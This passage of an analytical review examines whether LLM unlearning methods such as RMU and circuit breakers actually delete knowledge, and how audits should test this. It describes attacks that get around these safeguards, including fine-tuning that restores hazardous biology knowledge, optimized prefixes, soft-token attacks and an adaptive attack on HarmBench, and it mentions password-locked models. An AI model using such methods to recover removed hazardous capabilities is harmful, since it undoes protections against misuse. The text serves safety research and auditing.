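Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, distinguish removing a fact from hiding it behind false ones, which they call obfuscation. In their definition, a model has unlearned a fact if it is about as uncertain of the answer as a model trained without that fact. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_y P(y)\ln P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$. Suppose there are five possible birthplaces for a person. A model with no idea gives each a probability of 20 percent, and the entropy is $\ln 5 = 1.61$. If obfuscation only splits the probability evenly between the true birthplace and one false one, the entropy is 0.69. Anyone who can rule out the false birthplace then has the true one.

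Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with facts about real people. One obfuscation method trains the model on passages about other people, with those people's names replaced by the target's. The original model answered 74.3 percent of five-option questions about the targets correctly. After obfuscation it answered 36.7 percent correctly, with an entropy of 1.10. Their own method trains the model to give every option the same probability. It lowered accuracy to 18.9 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, and raised the entropy to 1.61. The model also refused 92.7 percent of open-ended questions about the targets.

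Sun and colleagues conclude that their method truly removes the knowledge, but they tested it only by asking questions. The method trains the model to produce the same even probabilities that score well on their test. A trigger that recognized a person's name and evened out the probabilities would also pass. They did not test RMU, but a model that picks letters at random because its activations are scrambled could also have an entropy close to 1.61. Their definition helps detect methods that add false facts, but it doesn't distinguish interruption from deletion.

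### Two scores of almost zero

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that two models can both score near zero on forgotten text yet differ greatly in how much accuracy they regain after brief retraining. They put the model Yi-6B through 100 successive removal requests, each time training it on random labels in place of the correct ones. With small training steps, its accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9 to 0.4 percent, and brief retraining brought it back to 80.5 percent. With steps ten times as large, accuracy fell to 0.0 percent, and retraining raised it only to 4.3 percent.

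Neither model is a good example of deletion, because both also dropped below 1 percent on text they were supposed to keep. Much of what the first model recovered was probably its general command of language. Some of the retraining also used the forgotten texts themselves, which could have taught a model the material again. Xu and colleagues did not test RMU or RR. Their results support the limited conclusion that a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether a loss is permanent.

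### Who could be misled

Misunderstanding the word "unlearning" matters most for a developer about to publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads a model trained with RMU can recover most of its hazardous biology knowledge with brief fine-tuning. But a developer who reads that RMU makes a model unlearn this knowledge, and then sees a WMDP score close to guessing, may think the weights are safe to publish.

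Regulators are further from the technical details. Bogen and colleagues quote the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, written for governments, which says that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including some that could help people make biological weapons. This hedged claim may be fair for a hosted model, but a regulator could easily take it to mean that a removed capability stays removed in a downloaded copy. If a rule then required developers to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, a developer could try to comply by applying RMU and reporting a low WMDP score.

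The third case involves personal data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Ren and colleagues list three: the data is no longer necessary, a company processed it unlawfully, or the person has withdrawn consent. Bogen and colleagues say people still debate how the article applies to trained models. They expect that methods that can't guarantee removal would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required removing training data.

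Ren and colleagues imagine a public service in which people send requests and the developer releases an updated model. Suppose a woman asks for the removal of her medical history, and the developer trains the model to produce gibberish whenever her name appears. She can type her name into the chatbot and see that it reveals nothing about her, but she can't tell from this whether the model still holds her data. The gibberish might even draw attention to her, since other names would get normal answers. Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues designed their methods to prevent misuse, not to meet requests like hers, so the danger here comes from using the word "unlearning" for both purposes.

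Some evidence suggests that readers overlook the limits of these methods. Li and colleagues warned that testing only on WMDP "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but Thaker and colleagues cite four later papers that did just that. A paper's warning therefore doesn't always reach the people who use its methods, even when they are specialists. These examples are not evidence that the word "unlearning" has led a developer to publish a dangerous model or a regulator to approve one.

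### What the original papers claimed

Li and colleagues reported RMU's main weakness, which is that fine-tuning can undo it, and intended the method for models that stay on a provider's servers. After later reading an analysis of the junk that RMU adds to a model's activations, Nathaniel Li, the paper's first author, questioned in an online comment whether RMU should still count as unlearning. Li suggested that "circuit breaking" might be a better description.

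This answers a charge of concealment, but it doesn't justify the name. The word "unlearning" is in the method's name and the paper's subtitle, so people repeat it whenever they mention either, but they don't need to mention the fine-tuning result. Li and colleagues also went beyond their evidence when they argued that an unlearned model would lack hazardous knowledge, since a model that regains its knowledge through fine-tuning may never have lost it.

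Zou and colleagues do not claim that circuit breakers make a model forget. The name is fair, because an electrical circuit breaker stops the current but leaves the wiring in place, and anyone who can open the box can switch it back on. Their statement that the method removes a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs" is harder to defend. If it applies only to users who can do no more than send prompts, it describes the model's behavior and implies nothing about its stored knowledge. But they also tested attackers who altered the model's activations, so a reader could reasonably take the statement to cover people who hold the weights. Tampering experiments have since contradicted that broader reading.

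The narrower reading is also too strong, because Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded on every HarmBench request without changing the weights. Zou and colleagues had good evidence that circuit breakers greatly reduced harmful output under the attacks they tried, but they wrote "removed", which was inaccurate. They were overconfident about how well the method works, which is different from presenting interruption as deletion.

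### Audits that find knowledge a model never had

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attack can make a model output a forgotten fact even when the fact was not in its weights. Critics can therefore also overstate their case if they treat a successful attack as proof that the model had kept the fact.

A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. In a *soft token attack*, someone with access to the model's weights adjusts these numbers directly until the model produces a chosen text. On Llama 2, getting an answer about one of TOFU's invented authors took an average of 2.95 soft tokens if the model had learned about the authors and 3.07 if it had never seen them. After unlearning, it took between 3.06 and 3.40, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of the differences was statistically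 significant.

The attack could even make models produce random strings. One soft token was enough for 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. With 94 possible characters, a string of 150 contains

$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits}$$

of information. A soft token in these models consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers, so it has plenty of room for that much. The auditor has to know the target text in advance and in effect writes it into the prompt in another form.

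Feng and colleagues raise a similar doubt about ordinary text. Łucki and colleagues raised RMU's biology score to 53.9 percent with a 100-token prefix. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a prefix of that length could carry roughly 1,500 bits. Listing the correct letters for 55 percent of the test would take about 1,430 bits, so the prefix could in principle have contained them.

That calculation shows only that the prefix could hold the answers. The researchers had fitted it to six questions, so it is unlikely to have contained the answers to more than a thousand others. It may more plausibly have taught the model a general trick, such as always choosing the longest option. That trick scores 46 percent on this test, and a prefix can encourage it with very little information.

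Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorized the biology test, then used seven questions to find a prefix that worked on the copy. The same prefix raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They take this as a sign that prompts can add knowledge, though the prefix might instead have helped the model use what it already knew or exploit patterns in the answer options. Nobody had made the original model forget anything, so a similar rise in an RMU model isn't enough to prove that hidden knowledge has returned.

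The question format also affects the result. When Feng and colleagues had the RMU model write out its answers instead of choosing letters, the prefix brought accuracy to only 26.3 percent. Fine-tuning can also mislead. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have remembered TOFU's invented authors, yet when they trained it on questions about some of them, it got better at questions about the others.

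### What a fair audit needs

The most important control is a model that never learned the material but undergoes the same attack. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, a study of unlearned models trained on TOFU. They fine-tuned each model on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on the rest, then did the same with a model that had never seen any of those authors. If 40 percent of the missing facts came back in the unlearned model and 15 percent appeared in the control, only the 25-point difference would count as evidence of retained knowledge.

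They also examined 398 unlearned models without retraining them. For each question about a forgotten author, they estimated which words the model's middle layers were preparing to produce, and checked whether the author's name was among the top ten. They counted only questions where the model did not give the name in its answer. They then placed each model on a scale between the never-trained model and the original:

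$$J = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of questions for which the name was among the top ten. If $A$ is 60 percent for the original model, 20 percent for the never-trained one and 55 percent for the unlearned one, $J$ is 0.875. The median $J$ for models unlearned with RMU was 0.88, almost the same as in the original. For NPO the median was 0.00. Across all eight methods, 73 percent of the models had significantly more access to the names than the never-trained model did.

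Models with higher scores tended to recover faster when retrained, though the scores couldn't be used to predict which facts would return. But when Song and colleagues trained models to get a low score, the measurement missed knowledge the models still had, and the models recovered more of it after retraining. An auditor therefore needs some tests that the developer hasn't trained the model to pass.

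An audit can miss knowledge that a model has, as well as report knowledge that it lacks, so the audit also needs to be tested on a model known to contain hidden knowledge. The password-locked models that Le, Tan and Williams-King built would work, because entering the password shows that the knowledge is there. If an audit finds nothing in a locked model, its failure to find anything in an unlearned one is little evidence that the knowledge is gone. Feng and colleagues add that auditors should limit and report how much information an attack could feed into the model, and test for the same knowledge in several formats.

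The main finding about interruption, that RMU and RR leave knowledge in the weights, holds up under these standards because the evidence for it doesn't depend on the attacks that can produce false positives. In O'Brien and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the filtered models served as the necessary control. They went through the same fine-tuning as the circuit-broken models and did not improve. The longest-option trick can't by itself explain how ten unrelated examples raised RMU's score to 61.6 percent.

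### What an accurate claim would state

An accurate claim about an interrupted model would specify which behavior stopped, what access the testers had, and whether anyone had shown that the knowledge was gone. For Zephyr-7B with RMU, it might read: "This model scores close to guessing on the WMDP biology questions, even with simple rewording. People who hold the weights can restore most of the original score with brief fine-tuning, so the knowledge has not been removed." A company that hosts the model could add that its customers can't fine-tune it, if that is true.

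A developer who wants to claim that the material was deleted should also report how the model compares with one that never learned it, after both receive the same retraining, and specify the kind and amount of retraining used. Without this comparison, the developer can still describe what the safeguard stops, but should state that deletion is untested.
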